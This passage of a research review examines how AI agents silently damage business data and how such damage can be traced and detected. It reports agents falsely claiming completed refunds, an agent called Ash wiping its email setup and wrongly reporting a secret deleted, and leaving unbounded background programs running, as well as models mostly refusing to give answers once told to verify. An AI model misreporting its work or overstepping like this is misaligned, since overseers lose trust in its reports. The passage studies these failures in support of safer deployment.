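The open-weight models mostly reported the suspect count despite the warning, but expressed less confidence in it. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", their wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, which shows that they could use the evidence.

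GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most wrong answers without help and the fewest after a warning. It had become good at acting on evidence but not at looking for it. Telling the three GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves nearly eliminated wrong answers, but also cut their correct answers on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues suspect the models mostly refused to give a count.

These experiments concern wrong answers rather than incorrect changes to system state, but they suggest that an agent may ignore damage even when it can see the evidence.

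### What database logs changed

Gupta and colleagues tested whether seeing more state helps agents in their ServiceNow installation. Their benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent had to complete about 13 steps without breaking a stated constraint, such as a limit of three active incidents per user. Each agent tried the tasks once with only tool responses and once with logs of database changes as well. The logs showed the old and new value of each changed field, including fields changed by hidden workflows. They left out some background system tables, and agents still could not see the workflows' rules.

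| Model | Completed, responses only | Completed with no constraint broken, responses only | Completed, with logs | Completed with no constraint broken, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so GPT-5.1 went from one fully correct task to seven. Together, the four models completed 10 of 200 runs without breaking a constraint when they saw only tool responses, and 37 when they also saw the logs. That is nearly four times as many, but the number of failed runs fell by only about a seventh, from 190 to 163.

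With the logs, the agents completed more jobs, and the share of completed runs that broke no constraint rose from 17% to 44%. But the number of runs that completed the job and broke a constraint fell only from 49 to 47.

In another 50 tasks, models did not have to act. They were given a finished sequence of actions and had to name the broken constraint and the action that broke it. Their accuracy was 4% to 6% with tool responses and 24% to 42% with the logs. On sequences with only one violation, accuracy rose from 10–20% with tool responses to 70–80% with the logs, so poor visibility explains most of the failure in simple cases. Sequences with several violations were about twice as long, at roughly 109,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models lost track of the earlier parts.

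The remaining failures on the longer jobs have several causes. Agents did not accurately track users and assets as changes accumulated. In the clearance cascade, for example, a log would show that User X's clearance had dropped, but the agent would still have to remember this when assigning the next asset. Agents also generally did not try to undo violations. Some jobs were impossible without breaking a constraint, and no model identified any of these, although the prompt asked models to report such cases.

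The test probably caused some of the failures, because the prompt told agents to follow, in order, steps that the researchers had chosen to trigger violations. The percentages are probably also out of date, since the models date from late 2025 and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The comparison still shows that missing information was a serious obstacle and that supplying it was not enough.

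Providing logs also doubled Sonnet 4.5's average cost per task, from $1.79 to $3.60. Many companies would hesitate to give an agent such logs because the logs can be slow to produce and often require privileged access.

### Predicting side effects

Without logs, an agent would have to predict what its writes will change. Gupta and colleagues gave models between one and five actions and asked them to list every resulting change in the database. They scored each list by its overlap with the real one:

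overlap = changes in both lists ÷ changes in either list

If a model predicts 10 changes and gets five of them right, but the system makes 20, the overlap is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. The average overlap was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5. The models predicted the complete list correctly in only 5% to 9% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 tended to predict far too few changes.

These scores show that general knowledge of business software is a poor substitute for knowledge of a particular installation. They do not show that the models reason badly. The prompt described the tables and tools and gave some examples, but it did not include the workflows' rules, and an experienced administrator who had never seen this installation would also have missed many of the changes. The scoring was also strict, since a prediction of "0" counted as wrong if the system stored "False".

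### Tools that return only part of the state

An agent that reads more data may still miss the relevant part if the tool leaves it out. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects agents to scientific databases, for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading information without warning.

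They confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases on 15 databases. They had written the test cases around suspected faults, so the share does not measure how common such failures are. In 52 cases the problem was in the API, the interface through which programs query the database. In another 25 it was in the wrapper, the code that turns the API into a tool for agents. For example, ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, combines submissions from many laboratories into an overall classification. Its API identifies the submissions that contribute to the classification, but the wrapper dropped that field, so an agent could read every submission and still not know which ones counted.

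The agent in this audit usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but it often failed to mention that a result might be cut short. When Dip and colleagues queried 15 public research APIs themselves, 11 responded to at least one plausible mistake in a request as if nothing were wrong. In the worst case, the API ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

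A company that gives its agent a tool for checking its writes therefore has to test that tool too. In the invoice example, a tool that returned everything in the charity's account record except the tax category would have reassured the agent without giving it any relevant information.

### Reports of completion that the system contradicts

Agents also make false reports when they could check the evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, of which 1,730 ended in the wrong state. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs, or about 6% of all runs. In a typical case, it told the customer that a refund had gone through when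 the database had no record of one.

Such claims accounted for 45% of the failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but only 3% at the telephone company, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. This may have kept the agents' reports accurate, but the telephone tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani calls for tests in more settings of this kind. Reasoning did not protect against false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, made them in 79% of its failures, the highest rate of any model.

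*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes false reports in a less controlled setting. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It proposed a drastic alternative, and when the researcher approved, it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Wiping the setup had also cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, so it could no longer check whether its report was true.

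In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and monitor it. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and conflicts between the programs, but it left the two existing programs running. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures occur and did not estimate how often.

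Checking an agent's report against its tool calls can expose a claim about a refund the agent never requested, but this check would have found nothing wrong with the report from the supplier's agent.

### Could better models learn the hidden rules?

Gupta and colleagues argue that agents should learn through experience how a system behaves. An agent would predict the log of changes before each write, then compare its prediction with what happened and correct its model of the system. It would also make trial writes, called probe actions, to test guesses about a workflow. The researchers leave the training to future work.

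There are good reasons to expect progress. Hidden workflows are programs, and most respond the same way to the same conditions, so agents have a regular pattern to learn. Models already identified most single violations when they could see the logs. Training can also improve how agents handle faults that raise an error. Kraishan cites an earlier system, PALADIN, in which training on failed tool calls raised the recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. *Bench2Robust* (2026) extends such training to faults that raise no error, including partial data and out-of-date values. However, these faults change only what the tool returns, so training on them can teach an agent to doubt a tool's output but not to anticipate a hidden workflow.

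Larger models alone may not be enough to make agents recover reliably from faults. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task completion but only 5 in recovery from faults. Six models are a small sample, and better training could change the relationship.

A more basic difficulty is that learning requires feedback. If an agent receives "1 row updated" after every change of country, harmful or not, it will learn nothing about the tax rule from those messages. It would need logs, further reads or news of later complaints, at least during training. Even with full logs, it might not encounter the relevant case. If one customer in 500 has an exemption certificate, an agent that changes the country for 500 randomly chosen customers has about a 37% chance of never encountering one.

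An agent could fill such gaps with probe actions, but a probe on a live system changes real data. To test whether a change of country affects exempt customers, the agent would have to risk resetting one customer's tax category. A test copy of the system avoids this risk if it has the same rules and includes exempt customers. The agent would also have to repeat its probes whenever a developer changed a rule.

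Letting the agent read the rules may be easier. An agent that had read the tax rule's code could have looked for a certificate before it changed the charity's country. But in an installation with more than 4,000 business rules, the agent would first have to find the relevant ones and work out how they trigger each other.

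## Why does the failure appear later and somewhere else?

Damage that an agent does not notice stays in storage until some program reads it. The charity's wrong tax category did no harm for weeks because nothing used it. In the meantime, other programs may copy the damaged data, and the program that produces a visible error may be working correctly.

### From the write to the complaint

The silent period is the time between the damage and the moment someone notices it. It has two parts:

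silent period = time until a program acts on the damaged data + time until someone notices the result

Suppose the supplier's agent changed the charity's country on 10 March. The billing program read the tax category 22 days later, on 1 April. The bookkeeper queried the invoice eight days after that, on 9 April, so the silent period was 30 days.

The first part depends on when programs read the data and has little to do with how serious the damage is. If the agent had made the change on 31 March, the wait would have been one day. When a program runs at fixed intervals and the damage occurs at a random moment in between, the average wait is half the interval, or about two weeks for monthly billing and six months for an annual tax return.

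Whether anyone notices the error depends on who receives the result. A bookkeeper checks invoices and will probably object to an overcharge. A customer who pays too little has less reason to complain, and a slightly wrong figure in an internal report may never stand out.

The billing program has no fault, but an investigator would naturally start there because the error appeared on its invoices. Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro describes a real chain of this kind in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). In a 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, a permissions change made a database query return duplicate results. A second system turned them into a valid configuration file, which a third system rejected because it exceeded a size limit. The outage was easy to notice, but the system that failed was two steps away from the one someone had changed.

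### How the damage spreads

Suppose an agent damages 10 records a day and nobody notices for 60 days. Each wrong record feeds four derived records, such as an invoice, a search-index entry, a line in a report and a row in a file for a business partner. The number of records to repair is

10 × 60 × (1 + 4) = 3,000

Of these, 600 are the original wrong records and 2,400 are derived from them. If someone had noticed the error after five days, the total would have been 250.

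The real number could be higher or lower. If each derived record fed two more, the total would rise to 7,800. If all 600 wrong records fed a single revenue figure, there would be fewer records to repair, but everyone who relied on that figure would have the wrong number.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports a case from the personal-assistant system that lost its replies to HEARTBEAT.md. For about five months, two scheduled jobs passed unrecognised options to the program that saves notes. Each time, the program discarded the content, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned success. The 327 resulting notes entered the search index, a weekly review and a nightly report. The operator discovered them only after asking an unrelated question and getting a count of zero that should have been positive. Ordinary scripts made these calls,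 but an agent making the same calls would have received the same false confirmation.

Long delays also occur in conventional software. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, describes a study of 19 efforts to recover lost or damaged data. The hardest cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the bug responsible reached production. By then, the clean backups may be gone. The chapter distinguishes sudden losses from creeping ones, such as ten deleted rows a minute over several weeks. An agent that makes an occasional bad write causes creeping losses, so no single day looks unusual.

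### Silent periods in one agent system

The most detailed record of such delays is *When Errors Become Narratives*, an earlier study of the same assistant by Wei Wu, who built and operates it. It covers the 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached production, went unnoticed while all automatic indicators looked healthy, and ended with a full written analysis. The problems went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

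| What happened | Silent period |
|---|---|
| The agent's notes in a control file muted its replies | 13 hours |
| A function looked for a configuration file in the wrong places and fell back to an unfiltered mode | 5 days |
| A monitoring script crashed on malformed text, and nothing monitored the script | 7 days |
| Backups to an external drive failed because the operating system blocked them | 60 days |

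According to the study, how long a fault stayed silent depended on where it was and had little to do with how complicated the code was. Tests usually caught bugs inside a component quickly. The faults that stayed silent longest were at "seams", the study's term for the places where one correct component meets another, the operating system, or the people who install it.

The second case in the table shows why tests miss such faults. The function's tests kept passing because the developers had set up the test files with the same wrong assumption about where the configuration file would be. In another incident, a program extracted the parts of a model's answer by counting lines. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. The model's answer was readable and the program counted correctly,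 but nobody had checked that the model would always use the format the program expected.

The charity's invoice fits this pattern because the fault was in how the tax rule and the certificates interacted. A lost update also fits, since it requires two writers that each behave correctly.

People caught about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output. They noticed, for instance, that a daily digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but this partly reflects how the study chose its incidents, since a fault that a test caught never became a silent failure. In the operator's experience, noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

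### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

The study divides the causes of nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the problem, and the concealer is the gap that keeps people from noticing the problem.

Its most striking example involves a nightly job that looks for themes in about 290 stored notes. One language model extracts points of interest from the notes, and a second combines them into a report. The incident went as follows:

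1. A malformed character in text from the web cut off a request to the first model, and the server answered with an error.
2. The job's logging function wrote the error message to the same output channel that the job used for results.
3. The job stored the message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", in its cache as if the model had found it in the notes.
4. The second model received a cache full of such messages, with instructions to find connections between them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although nothing had happened at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.
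5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The incident was unrelated to, and happened before, the real security breach described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The table applies the three layers to this incident and to the invoice.

| | Invented platform crisis | Charity's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a malformed character | a change of country |
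| Amplifier | error messages shared a channel with results | the tax rule had no exception for certificates |
| Concealer | no check recognised error text in a report | the tool response left out the tax category |

The division is useful for deciding what to fix. The most important repair was a short redirection of the log messages to a separate error channel. Removing the malformed character that started the incident would have achieved little, because the web will always contain others. Every recurrence in the study followed a repair that addressed only the trigger. Resetting the charity's tax category to "exempt" would be the same kind of repair for the supplier, because the next exempt customer to move would have the same problem.

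### Failures that look like normal output

The invented crisis is one of the fail-plausible failures mentioned earlier. A believable false report lengthens the silent period. If the digest had not arrived, the user would probably have asked why, but a fluent digest arrived on schedule and gave them no reason to ask.

The damage was also harder to notice because a language model was reading the damaged data. A conventional program that expects a number and finds an error message will often crash, which alerts someone, but a language model can write fluent text about almost anything it receives.

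The study documents three more cases. In one, the system stored an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model claimed to be following up on the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. In another, a model saw a list of research papers relevant to the user's project and announced a public release of the project that had never happened.

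In the remaining case, the misleading content came from a simple script, not from a model inventing something. When a model call failed, the script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. The invoice case is similar because a conventional program produced a normal-looking document from wrong data.

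### How far the study can be generalised

The figures describe one system on one computer with one human operator. The 70% share may reflect an unusually attentive user, a limitation acknowledged in the study. The operator and an AI collaborator, Claude, classified the incidents without independent coders, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and the study. Most incidents were faults in scheduled jobs and monitoring, so the silent periods are only a rough guide to how long an agent's bad write might go unnoticed.

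The study also includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so it is most likely to miss those with the longest silent periods. For example, the operator found the 327 empty notes on 28 September 2026, after about five months, so the jobs had probably been producing them since around the end of April. The notes were accumulating while the study was counting incidents, and their silent period was more than twice the longest in the study.

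### Why the cause is hard to trace

Once the bookkeeper complains, someone at the supplier has to work backwards from the invoice. The tax table holds "standard", but that value does not show who or what put it there. The agent's log is one of thousands from that month, and it shows a successful change to a different table.

Several writers may have changed the record since. Many tables store only the name of the last writer, so if a clerk corrected a spelling mistake in the same row on 20 March, the clerk's name would have replaced the earlier one. If all the agents share one database account, even a complete history of changes won't show which agent made each change.

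Error messages lose information as they pass between systems. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because the free quota at a backup model provider had run out. The provider had reported this, but each of three programs in turn passed on less of the message than it had received.

Diagnostic tools can also mislead. During the 60 days without backups, the operator tested and rejected six explanations. The operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools as well as the backups, so the tools returned empty results, which the operator's system recorded as normal. The cause finally turned up in the operating system's audit log.

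Agents on long tasks often replace earlier messages with summaries to save space, so part of the agent's context may no longer exist. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) points out that an agent may break a constraint because a summary left out the message that stated it. An investigator who has only the shortened context cannot tell whether the agent ignored the constraint or no longer had it.

Logs may also expire or never exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, half as long as the backup failure lasted. A company can keep its own copies for longer, but it has to check that they are complete. In February 2026, OpenAI learned from customers that some of its audit logs were missing (OpenAI, 2026). The system had not written them because a setting was absent, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the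 number of logs.

Even a complete log of the right run does not always show which step caused a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that a wrong decision at one step may surface only when later steps fail. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the faulty step in only 50.0%. Those methods started from the record of a failed run. After silent damage, an investigator must first find the run, even though its record looks like a success.

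### What a record must contain

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that investigators cannot recover causes from raw logs unless the system has recorded each step in a structured form. Ezell and colleagues list what developers and the companies that run agents should keep, including prompts, outside information the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, times, identifiers, and the exact versions of the model and tools. The list also includes the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. This is the most valuable item for silent damage because the tool's response omits the old and new values. The written reasoning is less dependable because it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

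The record also needs an identifier that links the agent's log to the stored data. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026), a method for evaluating agents without changing live data, marks every row an agent changes with the session, the operation and the time. A production database could keep the same details in a history table. Changes that the agent caused indirectly must carry the identifier too. A trigger can copy it easily because it runs in the same transaction as the original write, but a workflow that runs later has to receive the identifier with its instructions.

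For the charity, the entry for the tax category might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Operation | 4417, the same number as the change of country |
| Written by | tax rule, in response to the supplier's agent |
| Time | 10 March, 14:02 |
| Change | tax category, from "exempt" to "standard" |
| Request | support ticket asking for a new country |
| What the agent had read | the charity's account row, version 7 |
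| Software | versions of the model, its instructions, the tool and the tax rule |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar chain from source data to the changed record. The chain also records the permission the agent used, whether the action was reversible, and each handover when several agents share a task.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced an action from information that supports it. The airline customer's claim to have insurance influenced the agent's decision to cancel, but the reservation did not support it. If a log only lists the claim and the reservation in order, the investigator has to work this out. Wang and colleagues also found that few of the systems they reviewed were reported to have any protection against later changes to the record, which matters if the agent can write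 to where its logs are stored.

Derived records also need a link back to their source. Ding and colleagues describe the origin of a stored item as its source, time and the transformation that produced it. If the April invoice identifies the version of the tax record it used, the supplier can trace the bookkeeper's complaint to operation 4417 in two steps. The supplier can then search the history for every other category the same rule changed from "exempt" to "standard", and find affected customers who have not yet complained.

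## What can detect the damage?

A complete record lets the supplier trace a customer's complaint to the write that caused it. To find the damage before a customer complains, the supplier needs a check that gives a different result when the damage is present. No such check is possible if the damage changes nothing that the supplier observes.

### When detection is possible

In 1995, Sampath and colleagues defined a precise version of this condition in control engineering, called diagnosability. They treat a run of a system as a sequence of events, only some of which an observer can see. A hidden fault is diagnosable if, within a limited number of events after it occurs, the observations differ from those of every run without the fault.

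In symbols, let *s* be any sequence that ends with the fault *f*, and let *t* be the events that follow. Let *P* be the operation that deletes every unobservable event from a sequence. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, whenever *t* has at least *n* events,

every possible run *r* with *P*(*r*) = *P*(*st*) contains *f*

Suppose two of the supplier's customers, the charity and a company without an exemption certificate, move from Austria to Germany. The tax rule resets both tax categories to the German default, which is right for the company and wrong for the charity. The supplier's staff receive only the tool responses and a message after each monthly billing run.

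| Customer | Events | What the staff receive | What they receive with one more sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | country changes, category resets correctly, billing runs | "1 row updated", "billing finished" | "1 row updated", "billing finished" |
| Charity | country changes, category resets wrongly, billing runs | "1 row updated", "billing finished" | "certificate conflict", "1 row updated", "billing finished" |

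The sensor is a small program that looks up the customer's certificate whenever a tax category changes. It makes the damage diagnosable because it sends a message only when a customer with a valid certificate loses the exemption. Without it, the messages are the same for both customers, even after more months of billing. A plain log of category changes would not be enough, since it would have an entry for each customer.

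A complaint from the charity would also distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't satisfy the definition, because a customer may take any length of time to complain or may never complain.

Using sensors takes time and energy, so *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) reviews ways to use as few as possible. In one of its examples, the observer needs a second sensor only after the first has registered an event. The certificate lookup likewise runs only after a category has changed. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis note in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (1998) that engineers often design a system's controller separately from its diagnostic part, without explicitly considering whether faults will be diagnosable. A company makes the same mistake when it gives an agent write access first and thinks about monitoring later.

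*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this limit. In the file system HDFS, a snapshot should preserve a file as it was at a given moment. Because of a bug, some snapshots changed when a user later added data to the original file. The sequence of operations was the same in correct and faulty runs, so no check on the sequence could have found the bug. A check that compared the file's length in the snapshot with its original length found it.

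### What each method can reveal

The methods differ in what they compare, so each one misses some of the damage described earlier.

| Method | What it compares | Damage it can reveal | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back | the changed record with the intended values | a write that only partly took effect | the charity's tax category |
| Before-and-after comparison | the whole state at two moments | the charity's tax category | a forbidden cancellation |
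| Reconciliation | two independently kept records | a second refund | an error that both records share |
| Periodic scan | all stored records with a rule | the charity's tax category | the lost opt-out from marketing emails |
| Runtime check | the result of an operation with a rule, as it happens | the changed HDFS snapshot | anything for which nobody has written a rule |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested reading back the stored state after an unclear response, in a simulation with timeouts, delayed reads and partial writes. In one task, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. After an unclear response, a program read the stored state and repeated the call only if that state did not show the action's effect. With the most frequent faults, 20% of runs with this check repeated an action, compared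 with 72% when the agent simply tried again. The success rate was 100% with the check and 64% without it, with 25 runs for each version.

The success measure evidently ignored duplicates, since every run counted as a success even though a fifth of them contained a duplicate. Its stated condition covered only the customer's status and activation date. Any check tests only what its condition mentions, so it can miss other damage. In the paper's second task, recording an invoice, a check that the row existed would have passed even if the amount was missing.

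Because a read can return out-of-date data, the paper also allows the check to return "unknown", so that the program waits and reads again.

**Before-and-after comparison** can detect changes made by hidden workflows, but someone must decide which changes are acceptable. Most of the changes in the long ServiceNow log looked routine, and the comparison would also include other users' writes. Recording state can also slow the system. When Lou, Parikesit and colleagues recorded the internal variables of four distributed systems, throughput fell by more than half on average. In the airline example, the comparison would show only the cancellation that the agent requested, which would look correct to anyone who did not check the policy.

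**Reconciliation** can detect damage by comparing two records. For example, a company can find a duplicate refund by comparing its list of refunds with the bank's. The records have to be independent. Comparing the charity's invoice with the tax table wouldn't reveal an error in the table, because the billing program computed the invoice from it.

Users of ordinary software often find silent faults through mismatches of this kind. In Lou and colleagues' study of 109 failures, 34 reports included how users had noticed the problem, and the clue was always indirect. About a third of these users noticed errors in other requests, and the rest saw something odd in logs, files or performance. One user of the database HBase found that two commands for reading the same files returned different sizes. A Cassandra user found deletion markers in data they had never deleted anything from.

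A company can also compare a list of what should exist with what does. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal-assistant system in which a new daily job passed its tests and appeared in the job list, but never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler. A program now compares the job list with the scheduler's entries. At first the program also corrected the differences it found, but a bug caused it to create duplicate entries three times. The operator then adopted a rule that an audit must never change what it inspects.

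**Periodic scans.** A simple query could list every customer who has a valid certificate but whose tax category is not "exempt". If the supplier ran it every night, it would list the charity on the night of 10 March, three weeks before the first wrong invoice. A scan also finds damage that predates the query, whether an agent, a clerk or a program caused it. But it would not reveal the lost opt-out, because "yes" is a permitted value for marketing consent. It can also miss damage that appears and disappears between two scans, such as a file that was briefly public.

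**Runtime checks** reveal damage within seconds. They can also run repeatedly, which matters because many systems meet a guarantee at first and violate it later. In 74% of the 109 failures, a check could have recognised the violation from the information in a single component, without collecting data from the whole system.

However, the check has to test the right kind of rule. In 51% of the failures, the faulty function already contained basic sanity checks, such as checking that its inputs were valid. Lou and colleagues estimate that better checks of this kind could have caught only 9% of the failures. MongoDB, which leaves many internal checks on in production, had the lowest share of silent failures among the nine systems. But because a failed check stops the program, some users had crashes after an upgrade. A check can also run before a write and block it, like the gates that Reddy and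 colleagues tested.

### A second look by the same agent

The simplest safeguard is to ask the agent to check its own work. This adds little if the agent asks the same question with the same tool, because the answer will usually be the same whether or not there is damage. The supplier's agent read the charity's record back and found "Germany", as it would have for any customer.

Dip and colleagues measured how little repeating a question helped when a catalogue returned wrong counts. The table gives averages for seven open-weight models. The consistency queries are the extra counts described earlier, which must add up to the total.

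| Safeguard | Faulty runs that ended in a wrong count |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| The agent sees the responses to two identical calls | 74.9% |
| A judge model reviews the result, and a program blocks what it rejects | 70.8% |
| The same, but the judge also sees the consistency queries | 6.1% |
| A program runs the consistency queries and withholds any count that fails | 1.7% |

Adding a second model as a judge barely helped when it had no new evidence. The judge's ability to block the agent also mattered. When the judge saw the consistency queries but could only advise the agent, 71.2% of the faulty runs still ended in a wrong count.

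The consistency queries use the same interface as the agent's original question. They help because they are different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. A check through the agent's own tool can therefore be useful, as long as someone has worked out what to ask. For the charity, the useful question is about exemption certificates, which the agent had no reason to ask about.

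The 1.7% also overstates the program's success, because the program mostly prevented the agent from giving any count. Correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new types of fault that the researchers devised afterwards, the program reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. In one of these, the catalogue matched word stems instead of whole words in every query, so the counts still added up and the check never fired. A check on stored data also misses damage that leaves all the compared values consistent.

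### Rules from past failures and existing tests

Scans and runtime checks need rules, and writing them by hand for a large system takes a long time. Two research tools derive these rules from material that developers already have.

Oathkeeper, which Lou and colleagues built after their study of the 109 failures, starts from bugs that developers have already fixed. When they fix a bug, they usually add a test to confirm that the fix works. Oathkeeper uses this test as follows:

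1. It runs the test on the repaired program and on the faulty version, and records the events in each run.
2. It looks for patterns in the repaired run, such as "every *p* is followed by a *q*", using 18 templates.
3. It keeps the patterns that the faulty run breaks, because they probably relate to the bug.
4. It discards any pattern that fails in the program's other tests.
5. It watches for violations of the remaining rules in production.

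Oathkeeper derived 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and the messaging system Kafka. The researchers then reproduced seven failures that appeared 9 to 34 months later and had different causes. Oathkeeper caught six of them, in less than a second on average, and reduced throughput by 1.27%. But the researchers chose failures that broke guarantees related to the old failures, so this result does not estimate how often Oathkeeper would catch failures in general.

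T2C, the tool that caught the snapshot bug, can derive checks from any suitable test, including tests unrelated to past failures. One ZooKeeper test creates a temporary record called "/stest", disconnects the client and confirms that the record has disappeared. T2C extracts the confirmation step and replaces "/stest" with a placeholder, so the check applies to any temporary record. It also works out which operations must happen before the check. In production, the check runs whenever those operations occur, without the steps that would change data.

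Lou, Parikesit and colleagues built T2C, which turns developers' existing tests into checks. They used it to generate 672 checks for four systems and reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported. The checks caught 15 of the failures, with a median delay of 0.188 seconds, and reduced throughput by 4.0% on average. Developers had written the tests behind the successful checks an average of 3.9 years before the failures.

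Oathkeeper's method caught only five of the same 20 failures. But three of those were among the five that T2C missed, so the two together would have caught 18. T2C missed failures that had no suitable test. When the researchers wrote a new test for one of them, T2C caught that failure too.

Neither tool is certain to help the charity. Both look for bugs in server software, and neither study tested its tool on writes by agents. A company could apply the same idea to its business rules. For example, it could take a test that registers a certificate and expects the category "exempt", and turn it into a permanent check. But both tools keep only recent events in memory, so they could miss the charity's certificate if the charity registered it years before moving. A nightly scan avoids this problem because it reads the certificate from the database.

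### Checks that miss new failures, and checks that do nothing

Rules based on past failures are best at catching repeats. Wu reviewed 15 of the personal-assistant system's incidents to see what its automatic checks could have caught. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them and would have given a partial warning of two. For 13 of the 15, checks written afterwards now block at least half of failures of the same kind.

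The zero was almost guaranteed, because the study includes only failures that got past the checks. In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks missed the failure because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system, so more careful work on the existing checks would not have helped.

To find new kinds of failure, Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the system's messages as a user would, without writing any code. These readings kept finding more than the automatic checks did. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output also found real problems, including an invented report, but it had faults too, and once reported a complete message as cut off.

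Even a check for a known failure may not work. For months, 67 of the system's checks ran empty code. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field of a settings file, but the code for those 67 was in a field with a different name. The program had nothing to run, so it hit no errors and recorded a pass each time.

Wu discovered this through what the study calls sabotage validation. Before relying on a new check, the operator deliberately breaks the rule it should enforce, confirms that the check fires, and then undoes the change. One new check still passed after the operator broke its rule, and finding out why led to the discovery of the other empty checks. The practice also exposed checks that searched the program's files for a required line of text and found it only in their own code.

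The supplier could test its nightly scan this way on a copy of the database, by setting an exempt customer's category to "standard" and confirming that the scan lists that customer. Changing the customer's country through the agent's own tool would be even better, because it would also confirm that the copy has the same tax rule as the live system.

### Why most alarms can be false

A check that catches most damaging writes can still be impractical if it also flags many harmless ones. Suppose agents make 10,000 writes, 10 of which cause damage, and a check catches 90% of the damaging writes but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 9 damaging writes and about 100 harmless ones.

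| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging writes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless writes | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real. A person who needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm will spend about 18 hours finding nine damaging writes, and may start to dismiss alarms without looking.

The 1% false-alarm rate is realistic. In tests on Cassandra without any real failures, T2C raised 100 false alarms in 9,905 checks. A language model may do much worse. Dip and colleagues' judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones when it could see the consistency queries. At those rates, it would raise about 1,400 alarms on these 10,000 writes, and about eight would be real.

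The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common damage is. If 200 of the 10,000 writes were damaging, the original check would raise 180 real alarms and 98 false ones. A check can therefore look good in a trial with many planted faults and still overwhelm staff with false alarms in production, where damage is rare.

When damage is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few cases. Catching all 10 damaging writes would add just one real alarm, while lowering the share of harmless writes wrongly flagged to 0.1% would cut false alarms from about 100 to 10. If staff used two checks with the original error rates and investigated only the writes that both flagged, false alarms could fall to about one. Staff would then investigate about eight of the 10 damaging writes. These estimates hold only if the two checks make their mistakes independently.

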